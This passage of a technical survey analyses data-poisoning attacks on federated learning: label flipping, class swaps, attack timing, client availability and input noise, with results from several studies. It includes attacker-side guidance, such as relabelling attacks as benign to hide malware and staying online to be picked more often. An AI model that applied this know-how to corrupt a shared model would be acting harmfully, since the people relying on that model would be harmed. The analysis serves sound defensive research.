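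One likely reason is how concentrated the wrong labels were. In Karakulev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, an average client has 2,500 images and takes about 200 training steps per round. A client whose labels all follow one wrong rule can learn that rule thoroughly and return a model that applies it to every image. In Jiang and colleagues' runs, even the noisiest client had the right label on most examples of each class, so its own best model still predicted the right labels. After many local steps, what each client learned separately may matter more than the mix of labels across all clients.

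This is a conjecture, because the two studies also differ in how many rounds they run, what share of clients takes part and how long clients train locally. A direct test would move the same wrong labels from many clients to a few and keep everything else fixed.

### Why accuracy falls below the limits

With limited data, random flips make the right answer harder to learn even when they do not change it. At $\beta = 0.2$, the gap between two competing classes shrinks to 78% of its original size, and a simple sampling argument suggests that making up for this takes about 1.65 times as much data. Gholami and colleagues cite a much higher estimate for retinal scans, about four times as much data at 10% label noise and fourteen times as much at 20%.

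Memorisation is another possible cause. In centralised training, a network tends to learn the correctly labelled examples first and the wrong labels later, so its test accuracy rises and then falls. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern in federated training when the data were IID and every client had the same noise rate, but they did not find it consistently when noise rates differed between clients.

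Their test of batch size also counts against memorisation as the main cause in their setting. Halving the batch from 64 to 32 gives each client twice as many steps to memorise wrong labels, but with random flip rates from 0 to 40%, it raised FedAvg's F1 score from 73.4% to 79.5%. Doubling the batch to 128 lowered the score to 64.3%. They attribute the drop to undertraining, since clients that take fewer steps make less progress in a fixed number of rounds. Some of the shortfall in such experiments therefore comes from slow training. A clean baseline would reveal this, but their tables don't include one.

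Jiang and colleagues also found that with more label noise, the embeddings of the test images varied in fewer directions, which makes it harder for the head to separate the classes. Penalizing this collapse raised FedAvg's F1 score only from 73.4% to 75.7%.

The choice of measure can hide memorisation. *FNBench* mostly averages the F1 score over the last ten rounds, so a late drop lowers the result. *Local K-Similarity Constraint for Federated Learning with Label Noise* (2025) reports the best accuracy instead. Even by this lenient measure, FedAvg's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 41.9% on CIFAR-10 as the noise settings became harsher.

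Sampling a few clients per round makes the poisoned share fluctuate. Suppose 20 of 100 clients flip all their labels and the server picks ten clients per round, as in Jiang and colleagues' setup. The average round has two malicious clients, but about one round in nine has four or more. In about 2.5% of rounds, or three in 120, at least half of the clients are malicious. If they flip labels by a permutation, the wrong labels then equal or outnumber the right ones. If this happens near the end of training, the honest clients have little time to repair the damage.

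Skewed data can push the share of poisoned labels in one class over its limit while the average across classes stays low. Suppose one malicious client among 20 holds 60% of the shirts. Permuting its labels would change the most common label for shirts, because 0.6 exceeds 0.5, but uniform random flips would not, because 0.6 is below 0.9. This should matter most when $\alpha$ is very small. Karakulev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results barely changed between $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

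### Are permutations worse than random flips?

Several studies ran both attacks on the same data. In the table, "fixed" means that the attacker changes each class to one particular wrong label, or to one of a few neighbouring labels.

| Study and data | Flip rates | FedAvg, random | FedAvg, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues, retinal scans, four classes | Random 30–90%, fixed 40–90% | 70.1% | 53.8% |
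| Gholami and colleagues, diabetic eye disease, four grades | Random 30–90%, fixed 40–90% | 68.7% | 57.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, $\alpha = 1$ | 0–40% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, five blocks of sorted data per client | 0–40% | 60.1% | 54.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, CIFAR-100, $\alpha = 1$ | 0–40% | 40.1% | 45.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues, news articles, four topics | 0–40% | 63.1% | 59.6% |

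Gholami and colleagues report accuracies, while Jiang and colleagues report F1 scores. Gholami and colleagues' averages also make random flips look less harmful, because they include a mild 30% rate that the averages for fixed flips lack. Even if FedAvg had matched the clean model at that rate, its accuracy under random flips would have averaged at least 65.3% over the remaining rates on the retinal scans, still 11.5 points higher than under fixed flips. On the second dataset, the same calculation leaves a gap of 7.3 points.

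That gap fits the limits, because noise this heavy can push $\beta$ past 0.5, the limit for a fixed rule. $\beta$ passes 0.5 at a flip rate of about 56% when 90% of clients are noisy, and at about 83% when 60% are noisy. Both rates are within the range that Gholami and colleagues tested. For random flips among four classes, the limit is 0.75, and $\beta$ doesn't reach it until the flip rate is about 83%, even when 90% of clients are noisy.

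At low noise, it is less predictable whether fixed or random flips do more harm. In *FNBench*, fixed flips did less harm than random ones on CIFAR-100 and on the Dirichlet splits of CIFAR-10, and more harm on the other two datasets in the table. Random flips corrupted slightly fewer labels at the same nominal rate, because a random flip sometimes picks the right label again. At an average nominal rate of 20% on CIFAR-10, random flips made about 18% of labels wrong.

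With $\beta$ near 0.2, the formula predicts no tipping for clear images under either attack, so the differences must come from training. One possible reason is that random labels follow no rule, so a network can fit them only by memorising individual images, whereas a fixed rule is easier to learn. Learning the rule does little harm while the correct labels are in the majority, but a lot once they are not.

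*FedGSCA* (2025), a study of medical images, found that fixed flips did more harm than random ones, even at low rates. When clients' flip rates ranged from 0 to 20%, FedAvg's F1 score was 85.5% with random flips and 82.1% with fixed ones. With rates of 0 to 40%, the scores were 80.4% and 77.8%. Precision, the share of predictions of a class that are correct, differed more. At the lower rates, it was 90.3% with random flips and 80.7% with fixed ones. Fixed flips send all their errors to the same wrong class, so false positives build up there.

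### Accidents and attacks

A wrong label produces the same gradient whether it comes from an annotator's mistake or an attack. Any difference in effect between mistakes and attacks must come from which examples get wrong labels, which labels they get and which clients hold them.

Benchmarks of noisy-label learning mostly use synthetic flips. *FedNoisy* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) standardised 20 settings on six datasets. *FNBench* also includes versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labelled by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform. About 40% of those labels are wrong.

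These mistakes did far less harm than random flips. On CIFAR-100 with $\alpha = 1$, FedAvg's F1 score was 56.7% with the human labels. It was 27.2% with random flips, at rates rising from 0 to 80% across clients, which made about 39.6% of labels wrong. On CIFAR-10, the score was 83.4% with the human labels and 54.2% with random flips, although the random version had fewer wrong labels, about 36%.

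The human mistakes probably differ from the synthetic ones in two ways. People mislabel images that are hard to tell apart, so the clear images keep their labels. The mistakes are also spread across all clients, whereas in the synthetic version the noisiest clients have mostly wrong labels. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference matters. The noise rate alone is a poor guide to the damage, since scores differed by almost 30 points between two datasets with about 40% wrong labels. On the IID split of human-labelled CIFAR-10, plain FedAvg scored higher than every specialised method Jiang and colleagues tested.

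An attacker can deliberately choose the harmful pattern by flipping every label, with the same rule at every malicious client, in every round. Such coordination goes back at least to *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019), in which all malicious clients flip their labels in the same way. Uncoordinated random flipping is closer to accidental label noise. In the *FedSIR* runs, three clients in ten flipping labels this way did little more harm than three clients not taking part, unless they flipped nearly all their labels.

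## What happens when one class is relabelled as another, or two classes are swapped?

A client that changes the labels of one or two classes still trains on correct labels for the others, so most of the harm falls on the classes the attacker chose. Flipping all the labels damages the whole classifier, which the operator can see in the overall accuracy.

In one-way relabelling, the client labels every shirt "T-shirt". In a label swap, it also labels every T-shirt "shirt". In many-to-one relabelling, several source classes get the same target label. Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, call this multi-label flipping and relabel trousers, pullovers and dresses as sneakers.

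### How far each attack moves the boundary

All three attacks need to relabel half of a source class's training examples to change the model's answer on a clear image of that class, but they differ on ambiguous images. Suppose 60% of the images that look like $x$ are shirts and 40% are T-shirts. By the pooled-label formula, a fully trained model reproduces the mix of labels in the combined training data. The table gives that mix when a share $\beta$ of every relabelled class is poisoned.

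| Attack | Share labelled "shirt" | Share labelled "T-shirt" | Share labelled "bag" | Answer changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, shirt to T-shirt | $0.6(1-\beta)$ | $0.4 + 0.6\beta$ | 0 | $\beta = 1/6$ |
| Many-to-one, both to bag | $0.6(1-\beta)$ | $0.4(1-\beta)$ | $\beta$ | $\beta = 3/8$ |
| Swap, shirt and T-shirt | $0.6 - 0.2\beta$ | $0.4 + 0.2\beta$ | 0 | $\beta = 1/2$ |

One-way relabelling narrows the gap between the two labels from both sides, because each relabelled shirt removes a "shirt" label and adds a "T-shirt" label. The gap is $0.2 - 1.2\beta$, which reaches zero at $\beta = 1/6$. In a swap, relabelled T-shirts partly replace the lost "shirt" labels, so the gap is $0.2(1-2\beta)$ and stays positive until half the labels are wrong.

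The same algebra gives a rule for any image that can only be the source class or the target class. Under one-way relabelling, the model answers with the source class only if its true probability is above

$$\frac{1}{2(1-\beta)}.$$

Without an attack, the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.56 at $\beta = 0.1$, to 0.71 at 0.3 and to 0.83 at 0.4, so one-way relabelling moves the decision boundary into the source class. Accuracy on the target class improves, because the model now correctly classifies some T-shirts that it used to mistake for shirts. A swap leaves the boundary in place until $\beta$ reaches one-half and then reverses both classes at once. Below one-half, it still makes the boundary harder to learn from limited data, because the gap between the two labels shrinks. At $\beta = 0.3$, the gap is 40% of its original size.

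A swap can also make the model assign an image to a class that the attacker never touched. Suppose an image is a shirt with probability 0.5, a T-shirt with probability 0.1 and a coat with probability 0.4. If the attacker swaps shirts and T-shirts, the share for "shirt" falls to $0.5 - 0.4\beta$ while the share for "coat" stays at 0.4, so the model starts to predict "coat" at $\beta = 1/4$. One-way relabelling of shirts as T-shirts has the same effect at $\beta = 1/5$. The attack success rate doesn't count either error, because the image wasn't assigned to the target class, but source-class recall does.

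### Six class pairs, 50 clients

The best-known measurements of one-way relabelling come from Tolpegin and colleagues. They divided CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST at random among 50 clients, so each client had 1,000 or 1,200 images, with all ten classes in similar proportions. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five clients, had each train for one epoch, and took a plain average of their models. The researchers made between 2% and 50% of the clients malicious and ran each setting ten times.

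For each dataset, the experiments used one class pair that an unpoisoned model often confuses, one that it rarely confuses and one in between. The second column below shows how many of the 1,000 source-class test images the unpoisoned model assigned to the target class. The other columns show the loss in source-class recall, in percentage points, for each malicious client share $m$.

| Source to target | Confused without attack | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
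|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane to bird | 16 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 48.3 | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| Automobile to truck | 56 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 36.3 | 49.2 | 54.7 |
| Dog to cat | 200 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Trousers to dress | 18 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42.0 |
| Coat to shirt | 51 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 16.0 | 29.2 | 28.7 | 37.1 | 58.9 |
| Shirt to T-shirt | 118 | −1.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 | 43.4 |

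With 10% of clients malicious, the source class lost between 2 and 16 points of recall. At 40%, it lost between 37 and 73 points, and the CIFAR-10 model no longer recognised any dogs, though its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

Losing 69.2 points of recall in one of ten equally sized classes would by itself lower accuracy by 6.9 points. Accuracy fell by only 3.9, so the other classes must have gained about 30 points of recall between them. Most of the gain probably went to cats, since a model that never predicts "dog" can't mistake a cat for a dog.

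Tolpegin and colleagues measured this gain at their default of 10% malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, recall for the source class fell by 6.1 to 6.3 points and recall for the target class rose by 1.6 to 3.0 points. Recall for the other eight classes changed by at most 0.34 points in total. For dogs relabelled as cats, these figures imply a loss of about 0.3 points in overall accuracy, which an operator would hardly notice. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* attributes the difficulty of detecting the attack to its small effect on other classes.

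Differences of a few points between class pairs mean little in these experiments. With 10% of clients malicious, the paper gives the average loss from relabelling coats as shirts as 16.0 points in one table and 10.0 in another, although both are averages of ten runs.

### Why recall jumps from round to round

Much of this noise comes from the server's choice of clients. With only five clients in a round, the malicious share can be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, whatever the share in the whole population. Because all clients hold similar data and count equally, the malicious share of a round is also its $\beta$ for the source class. The next table shows how often each case occurs when the server draws five of 50 clients at random.

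| Malicious clients among the five | $\beta$ in the round | Probability the source class needs | Chance at $m = 10\%$ | Chance at $m = 20\%$ | Chance at $m = 40\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 57.7% | 31.1% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 35.2% | 43.1% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 6.7% | 21.0% | 36.4% |
| 3 or more | 0.6 or more | Source class lost | 0.5% | 4.8% | 31.0% |

When 10% of clients are malicious, they form a majority in about one round in 200, or once in a typical run, and when 40% are malicious, they form one in almost one round in three. The third column gives the thresholds the model would reach if the same mix of clients kept training it, but a single round moves the model only part of the way there.

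Tolpegin and colleagues compared consecutive rounds and found that recall for the source class could drop by 40 to 60 percentage points when three or four more malicious clients were selected than in the round before. Recall could rise by as much when three or four fewer were selected.

The final model depends on which clients took part in the last training round, so this table separates the runs by whether that round included a malicious client.

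| Source to target | Recall, none in last round | Recall, at least one in last round | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane to bird | 82.45% | 73.90% | 8.55 |
| Automobile to truck | 89.40% | 77.30% | 12.10 |
| Dog to cat | 73.10% | 57.50% | 15.60 |
| Trousers to dress | 96.25% | 84.32% | 11.93 |
| Coat to shirt | 89.60% | 51.50% | 38.10 |
| Shirt to T-shirt | 73.15% | 49.80% | 23.35 |

At $m = 10\%$, about 42% of last rounds include a malicious client. For coats, 42% of the 38.1-point gap is 16 points, which equals the average loss in the main results, though the match is looser for the other pairs. Few runs therefore lose close to 16 points. Roughly six in ten end with little damage, and the other four lose far more.

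Random client selection explains the jumps but not their size. When a last round did include malicious clients, it usually included just one, and at $\beta = 0.2$ the formula predicts errors only on coats the model was already unsure about. The model is unlikely to have been unsure about 38% of coats. Similarly, at $m = 40\%$, about a third of last rounds should have contained at most one malicious client, yet the average recall for dogs over ten runs was zero. The chance that all ten last rounds contained two or more malicious clients is about 2%, so either one malicious client is enough to reduce the class's recall to zero or the damage carries over from earlier rounds.

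Karakulev and colleagues' permutation runs showed a similar excess over the formula. The cause may again be that a malicious client learns its wrong rule thoroughly before the server averages the models. Its longer gradients for dogs also give it more than a one-fifth share of the influence on the plain average.

### Which class pair is the weakest?

Tolpegin and colleagues found that the classes a model already confuses are not consistently the most vulnerable to relabelling, although the boundary argument suggests they should be, because more of their images lie close to the boundary. Airplanes relabelled as birds lost the most recall at four of the seven shares of malicious participants, although the unpoisoned model made that mistake only 16 times in 1,000. Dogs relabelled as cats lost the most at two. On Fashion-MNIST, coats lost the most at five of the seven shares, although the unpoisoned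 model confused shirts with T-shirts more than twice as often as coats with shirts. They concluded that finding the most vulnerable pair may not be easy for an attacker.

Their measure understates the damage to easily confused pairs, though, because those classes have less recall to lose. An unpoisoned model recognises about 70% of dogs but more than 80% of airplanes. If we divide each loss by the recall the class had when the last round was clean, dogs lose the most at five of the seven shares. The gaps in the last-round table also grow with baseline confusion on CIFAR-10, from 8.6 points for airplanes to 15.6 for dogs. The correction doesn't help on Fashion-MNIST, where coats remain the weakest class at five of the seven shares. Baseline confusion is therefore a fair guide to the damage on CIFAR-10 but a poor one on Fashion-MNIST.

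Coats may be the exception because of a third class, pullovers. Recall falls with every misclassified coat, including those the model now labels as pullovers, and a coat that looks much like a pullover can be misclassified even if it looks nothing like a shirt. The baseline count covers only confusion with the target class, so it would miss these images.

A later attack measures the distance between classes instead. According to the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), the attacker runs its own data through a feature extractor, averages the vectors for each class and relabels examples from one class as the class with the nearest average. This requires a trained network, which an attacker who can only tamper with stored data may not have. The distance between two classes is also the same in both directions, so the attacker can't use it to decide whether to relabel shirts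 as T-shirts or T-shirts as shirts.

### Early attacks, late attacks and availability

If the last rounds matter most, an attacker who leaves early should have little effect on the final model. Tolpegin and colleagues tested this by letting malicious clients take part only in the first 75 of 200 rounds. Recall fell while these clients were present but recovered quickly afterwards, and the final models had roughly the same recall as unpoisoned ones. A few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to catch up.

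When malicious clients took part only from round 75 onwards, recall fell in the rounds that included many of them and soon recovered. The final model could still be noticeably worse. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, its source-class recall was about 10 points below that of an unpoisoned model.

An attacker can also try to be picked more often. Tolpegin and colleagues point out that Google's Gboard trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so many honest phones are unavailable during the day. An attacker could keep its own phones plugged in then. To simulate this, from round 75 on they gave each of the five places in a round a fixed probability, from 0.6 to 0.9, of going to a malicious client.

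With at least 10% of clients malicious, source-class recall over the last 125 rounds could fall by more than 20 points, and the drop grew with availability, the probability that each place in a round goes to a malicious client. With fewer malicious clients, availability made little difference. The reason is how many of a round's five places malicious clients can fill. At $m = 10\%$ there are five malicious clients, enough to fill them all, and they are in the majority in 68% of rounds at an availability of 0.6 and in 99% at 0.9. At $m = 4\%$ there are only two, so they can never be in the majority.

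*GShield* is a newer test of attack timing, with 50 clients, 25 of them in each round, and data split at $\alpha = 0.5$. Malicious clients began relabelling one class as another after 5, 10 or 15 clean rounds and continued until the end. The paper compares four existing defences but not FedAvg. On Fashion-MNIST with a quarter of the clients malicious, delaying the attack from round 5 to round 15 raised the final recall for the source class from 83.5% to 92.5% when the server took the median of the updates. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same delay did not raise recall (85.7% and 85.0%). A clean start sometimes helps, but it doesn't protect a model that malicious clients are still training in the last rounds.

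### When clients hold different data

Tolpegin and colleagues gave every client a similar mix of classes, so $m$ was a good estimate of the poisoned share of the source class. It isn't a good estimate when the mix differs between clients. In the circle-to-donut runs, attackers had half the weight in the average but held only a fifth of the circles, and they did no measurable harm.

In the network-traffic results in *GShield*, the damage did not increase steadily with the share of malicious clients. On CIC-Darknet2020, with an attack from round 5 and the median rule, source-class recall was 35% with 5% of clients malicious, 80% with 10%, 53% with 15%, and 1% with 20%. The malicious clients in the 5% run may have held more of the source class, which would explain the low recall, but skewed data can also lead the defence to discard honest updates.

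Once 20% or more of the clients were malicious, recall stayed below 6% under all four defences, wherever the attack started, while the F1 score for the whole model was between 0.70 and 0.74. Each round used 25 of the 50 clients, and at most 13 of the 50 were malicious, so malicious clients almost never formed a majority in a round, and such majorities can't explain the low recall. On a second traffic dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the same attack by a quarter of the clients left recall at 50% to 60% and F1 above 0.94.

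Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, also studied intrusion detection and reached a compatible conclusion. They found the effect of label flipping ranges from severe to highly mitigated, depending on the dataset and training settings, and that mitigation is difficult when clients differ.

*Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares relabelling on IID and non-IID data, and its results appear to show that skew makes the attack worse. Five of 20 clients labelled every handwritten 5 as an 8. Under four server rules designed to resist attackers, the model still recognised 53% to 60% of the 5s when the data were IID, about the same as FedAvg without an attack (60%). Under the same rules, it recognised 0% to 2% of them when most of each client's data came from a few classes.

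Recall for 8s, the target class, also fell, from about 80% to zero under three of the four rules, and recall for 9s fell to zero under three. One-way relabelling should make the model answer "8" more often, so the attack probably didn't cause the drop for 8s. More likely, the server rules discarded honest updates that looked unusual because they came from clients with unusual data. Li and colleagues compared the skewed runs with IID runs, not with an attack-free run on the same skewed split, so their results don't show how much of the drop for 5s was due to the attackers.

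Results also vary a great deal from one run to the next. Shrestha and Joshi (*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, 2026) relabelled every class $y$ as $y+1$, a permutation, but drew clients in much the same way as Tolpegin and colleagues. Ten of 50 clients were malicious, and ten clients took part in each of 100 rounds. At $\alpha = 0.5$, FedAvg reached 98.6% accuracy on handwritten digits without an attack. Under attack, accuracy over five random seeds had a standard deviation of 32.8 points and averaged 72.8%, which means at least two runs must have ended below 95%.

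Six or more of the ten clients are malicious in only about 0.2% of rounds, so a malicious majority does not explain the damage here either. Four or more are malicious in about 10% of rounds, which may be enough to cause the damage when clients hold skewed data. FedAvg averaged 79.6% at the more severe skew of $\alpha = 0.1$, so more skew did not lower the average further. With spreads this wide, one seed per setting gives little information about the typical damage.

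### Several source classes, and swaps

Relabelling more source classes should reduce overall accuracy further, because more classes can fail. Gupta and colleagues tested one-way and many-to-one relabelling, each with 40 clients, on data split at $\alpha = 0.9$. They raised the malicious share from 12.5% to 47.5%. When the server took the geometric median of the updates, a kind of average that resists outliers, accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 9.3 points with one class relabelled and by 12.4 with three. On Fashion-MNIST it fell by 10.5 and 13.2 points. Tripling the number of source classes therefore reduced accuracy by only about three more points.

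These figures don't isolate the effect of relabelling, because other malicious clients reversed the signs of their updates or added noise to them. The same problem affects the most striking result, in which FedAvg classified 940 of the 1,000 test images of trousers as sneakers when 42.5% of clients were malicious. Only 7 of the 40 clients were relabelling trousers. Five others reversed their updates, which can cancel the updates of about five honest clients, and five added noise. Even then, the relabelling clients would have had about 23% of the remaining votes, far below the half that the formula requires for clear images. Instability from the other attacks, or the four local epochs per round, may have caused the rest of the effect.

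In Li and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST experiments, relabelling two classes did not consistently do more harm than relabelling one. They relabelled sandals as bags in one set of runs, and both T-shirts and trousers as bags in another. At the milder of their two skews, overall accuracy was 1 to 6 points higher with two classes relabelled under all four of the existing server rules. At the stronger skew, it was higher under two rules and lower under the other two. The choice of classes, and which clients hold them, seems to matter more than the number of classes relabelled.

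Few studies test two-way swaps directly. Researchers more often relabel one class as another or permute all the labels, and a permutation can't show what happens when the attacker swaps two classes and leaves the other eight unchanged.

Two-class tasks are a partial exception, because swapping the classes means flipping every label. *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (2021) defines all three ways to flip labels for a detector that classifies network traffic as benign or as an attack. A client can relabel benign traffic as attacks, aiming for constant false alarms, or relabel attacks as benign, aiming to let malware through. It can also do both, aiming for zero accuracy.

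By the pooled-label formula, an attacker who wants to hide malware should relabel attacks as benign without also relabelling benign traffic as attacks. Traffic that is 60% likely to be an attack starts to pass as benign once one-sixth of such attack examples are mislabelled. If the attacker also relabels benign traffic as attacks, the threshold rises to one-half, because the extra relabelling cancels part of the effect.

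This prediction depends on the formula, which underestimated the damage in several of the experiments above. If a malicious client does harm mostly by returning a model that has thoroughly learned the wrong rule, a swap could ruin recall for both classes even when $\beta$ is well below one-half. Researchers could test this by giving the same clients the same data, relabelling one class in some runs and swapping two in others, and measuring recall for both classes as $\beta$ rises. Under the formula, one-way relabelling should lower recall for the source class and raise it for the target class even at small $\beta$, while a swap should leave both almost unchanged until $\beta$ approaches one-half.

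## What does noise in the features do?

A client that adds random noise to its images but keeps the correct labels still trains the model towards the right answers. But the noise can do harm, because it makes the client's data less useful and can alter parts of the network that all the clients share.

### Forms of feature noise

| Form | What the client does | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Additive Gaussian noise | Adds to every value a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ | Broad shapes, while faint detail disappears first |
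| Salt-and-pepper noise | Overwrites a random share of the pixels with black or white | The other pixels, exactly |
| Random rescaling | Multiplies some pixels by random factors | The rough brightness of each area |
| Shuffling a column | Deals one column of a table out again among the rows | The column's overall distribution, but not its link to the label |
| Full replacement | Swaps the whole input for random numbers | Only the label |

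The strength of noise with a given $\sigma$ depends on the scale of the pixel values. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), CIFAR-10 pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.25. Researchers usually rescale the pixels to a standard deviation of 1 before training, so noise with $\sigma = 1$ after rescaling is about as strong as noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ before it.

Clipping noisy pixels also reduces an image's average contrast. *RobustFed* (Tahmasebian, Lou and Xiong, 2021) adds uniform noise between −1.4 and 1.4 to pixels on the 0-to-1 scale, then clips the results back into that range. A black pixel stays black half the time and turns fully white one time in seven, so on average it becomes a dark grey of 0.32. A white pixel averages 0.68, so the average contrast between black and white falls to 36% of its original value.

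Some of these corruptions also occur by accident. *FedAgain* (2026), which classifies kidney stones from medical images, uses Gaussian noise to imitate thermal noise in a sensor. It corrupts only the training data of some clients and tests on clean images, which is the right design for measuring an attack.

### The gradient of a noisy example

The final-layer gradient is still $(p - e_y)h^\top$, but the client now computes the probabilities and the embedding from a corrupted image. Call them $\tilde p$ and $\tilde h$. If the client takes one step with learning rate $r$, the scores of a clean image with embedding $h$ change by

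$$\Delta z = r\,(e_y - \tilde p)\,(\tilde h \cdot h + 1).$$

The 1 comes from the constants $b$. Suppose the model gives a noisy shirt probabilities of 0.4 for "shirt", 0.3 for "T-shirt" and 0.3 for "coat". Then $e_y - \tilde p$ is (0.6, −0.3, −0.3), so the step raises the "shirt" score. In many image networks the embedding contains no negative numbers, so $\tilde h \cdot h$ can't be negative, and a step on a noisy shirt never lowers the "shirt" score of a clean shirt.

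If the noise hides the image completely, all the client's inputs look alike. By the pooled-label formula, the model learns to predict the client's own class proportions for these inputs, after which their updates to the model average to zero. This training is useless because users won't submit images of pure noise.

### A linear example

Take a detector that reads one measurement $x$ from network traffic. Attacks have $x = 1$ and benign traffic has $x = -1$. The targets are $t = 1$ and $t = -1$, and the model predicts $wx$. The weight that minimises the squared error is

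$$w = \frac{\sum x t}{\sum x^2}.$$

On clean data, $w = 1$. Now a client adds +1 or −1 to each measurement at random, in equal numbers.

| Traffic | Noisy $x$ | Target $t$ | $xt$ | $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Attack | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | −2 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Benign | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The numerator is 4 and the denominator is 8, so $w = 0.5$. The noise cancels in the numerator, but its spread increases the denominator. A clean attack now scores 0.5 instead of 1, which is still positive, so the detector still catches it.

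If only a share $\beta$ of the pooled data is noisy, the weight is multiplied by $v/(v + \beta s^2)$, where $v$ is the variance of the clean measurement and $s^2$ that of the noise. With $\beta = 0.3$ and both variances equal to 1, this factor is 0.77. If each client instead trains to its own optimum before the server averages, the factor is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

Shrinkage starts to change a model's answers when the model relies on several measurements with different variances. If a second, independent measurement has variance 0.1 and the same original weight of 1, the same noise cuts its weight to 0.25, compared with 0.77 for the first. A record with values −0.2 and 0.3 then scores 0.1 on the clean model, which classifies it as an attack, but −0.08 on the noisy one, which does not. Noise therefore weakens the model's use of low-variance measurements first, and records that depend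 on them are the first to be misclassified.

Shuffling the column shrinks the weight to $1 - \beta$ instead. A model with related columns can partly compensate by relying on them more.

### Small noise as regularisation

Long before federated learning, researchers added noise to training inputs on purpose, to stop networks from fitting each example too closely. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what this does. For a network with outputs $y_k(x)$ and squared error $E$, adding independent zero-mean noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each input has the same minimum, approximately, as training on clean inputs with the error

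$$E + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\int \sum_k\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 p(x)\,dx.$$

The extra term penalises steep slopes, so training favours functions that change gently with the input. Bishop derives this term by expanding $y_k(x + \text{noise})$ as a Taylor series. The first-order terms average to zero because the noise has zero mean. The second-order terms leave the squared slopes and a term with second derivatives. The second-derivative term vanishes near the minimum because the network's output there is close to the average target.

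The result holds only if the noise is small enough that the higher-order terms are negligible, the data is plentiful and the network is flexible. The linear detector has no higher-order terms, and minimising $\tfrac12(w-1)^2 + \tfrac12\sigma^2w^2$ gives exactly the weight of 0.5 found above.

Bishop also derives the penalty for cross-entropy when the outputs are separate yes-or-no probabilities. In terms of the score $a$ behind each probability $y$, the penalty is $y(1-y)(\partial a/\partial x_i)^2$. The factor $y(1-y)$ is about 25 times larger at a probability of 0.5 than at 0.99, so the smoothing acts mostly near the decision boundary. In a federation where a share $\beta$ of the data is noisy, the pooled objective contains only $\beta$ times the penalty.

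This effect is weaker when an attacker corrupts the stored data only once. Bishop's argument assumes fresh noise each time the network trains on an example. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, note that averaging over the noise takes many more presentations of the data. A fixed noisy copy contains only one noise sample per image, and the network can also memorise it.

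Their paper also describes how, with larger noise, the network learns the true function blurred by the noise distribution, so a sharp boundary between two classes becomes a slope about as wide as the noise.

### Experiments with mild noise

The most direct recent test is in *Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (2026), where Scott, Luo and Ho trained a small image network with FedAvg on ten clients, all taking part in each of 50 rounds. Some clients added Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ to a fixed subset of their images. The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

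| Noisy clients | Noisy images at each | Approximate share of all images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | SVHN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | None | 0% | 69.7% | 93.2% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 4% | 70.0% | 93.4% |
| 2 of 10 | 60% | 12% | 70.4% | 93.4% |
| 8 of 10 | 20% | 16% | 70.7% | 93.6% |
| 8 of 10 | 60% | 48% | 70.8% | 93.6% |

Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.4 points in every noisy setting. Each figure averages nine runs across three degrees of skew and uses the best of the last ten rounds. Scott and colleagues drew new noise each time a client used an image, as engineers do when they add noise to aid training, and they tested only one noise level. Their training loss also included a term that lets the network give less weight to uncertain images. An attacker who trained on one fixed noisy dataset with ordinary cross-entropy might not improve the model.

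Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, varied the strength of the noise and the share of noisy images, though in centralised training. They ran each setting ten times on CIFAR-10, corrupting between 0% and 100% of the training images. Accuracy on clean test images barely changed with $\sigma = 0.1$, but with $\sigma$ at 0.3 and 0.5 it fell as the share of noisy images grew. Salt-and-pepper noise had little effect even at its strongest. Accuracy was about 92% with 5% of pixels overwritten and about 91% with 20%.

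Training on noisy images also made the model better at classifying noisy inputs. When a fifth of the pixels in each test image were overwritten, a model trained without noisy images recognised about 25% of the images. A model trained with 10% to 20% of its images corrupted in the same way recognised about 91%. An attacker who adds mild noise may therefore make the model more robust.

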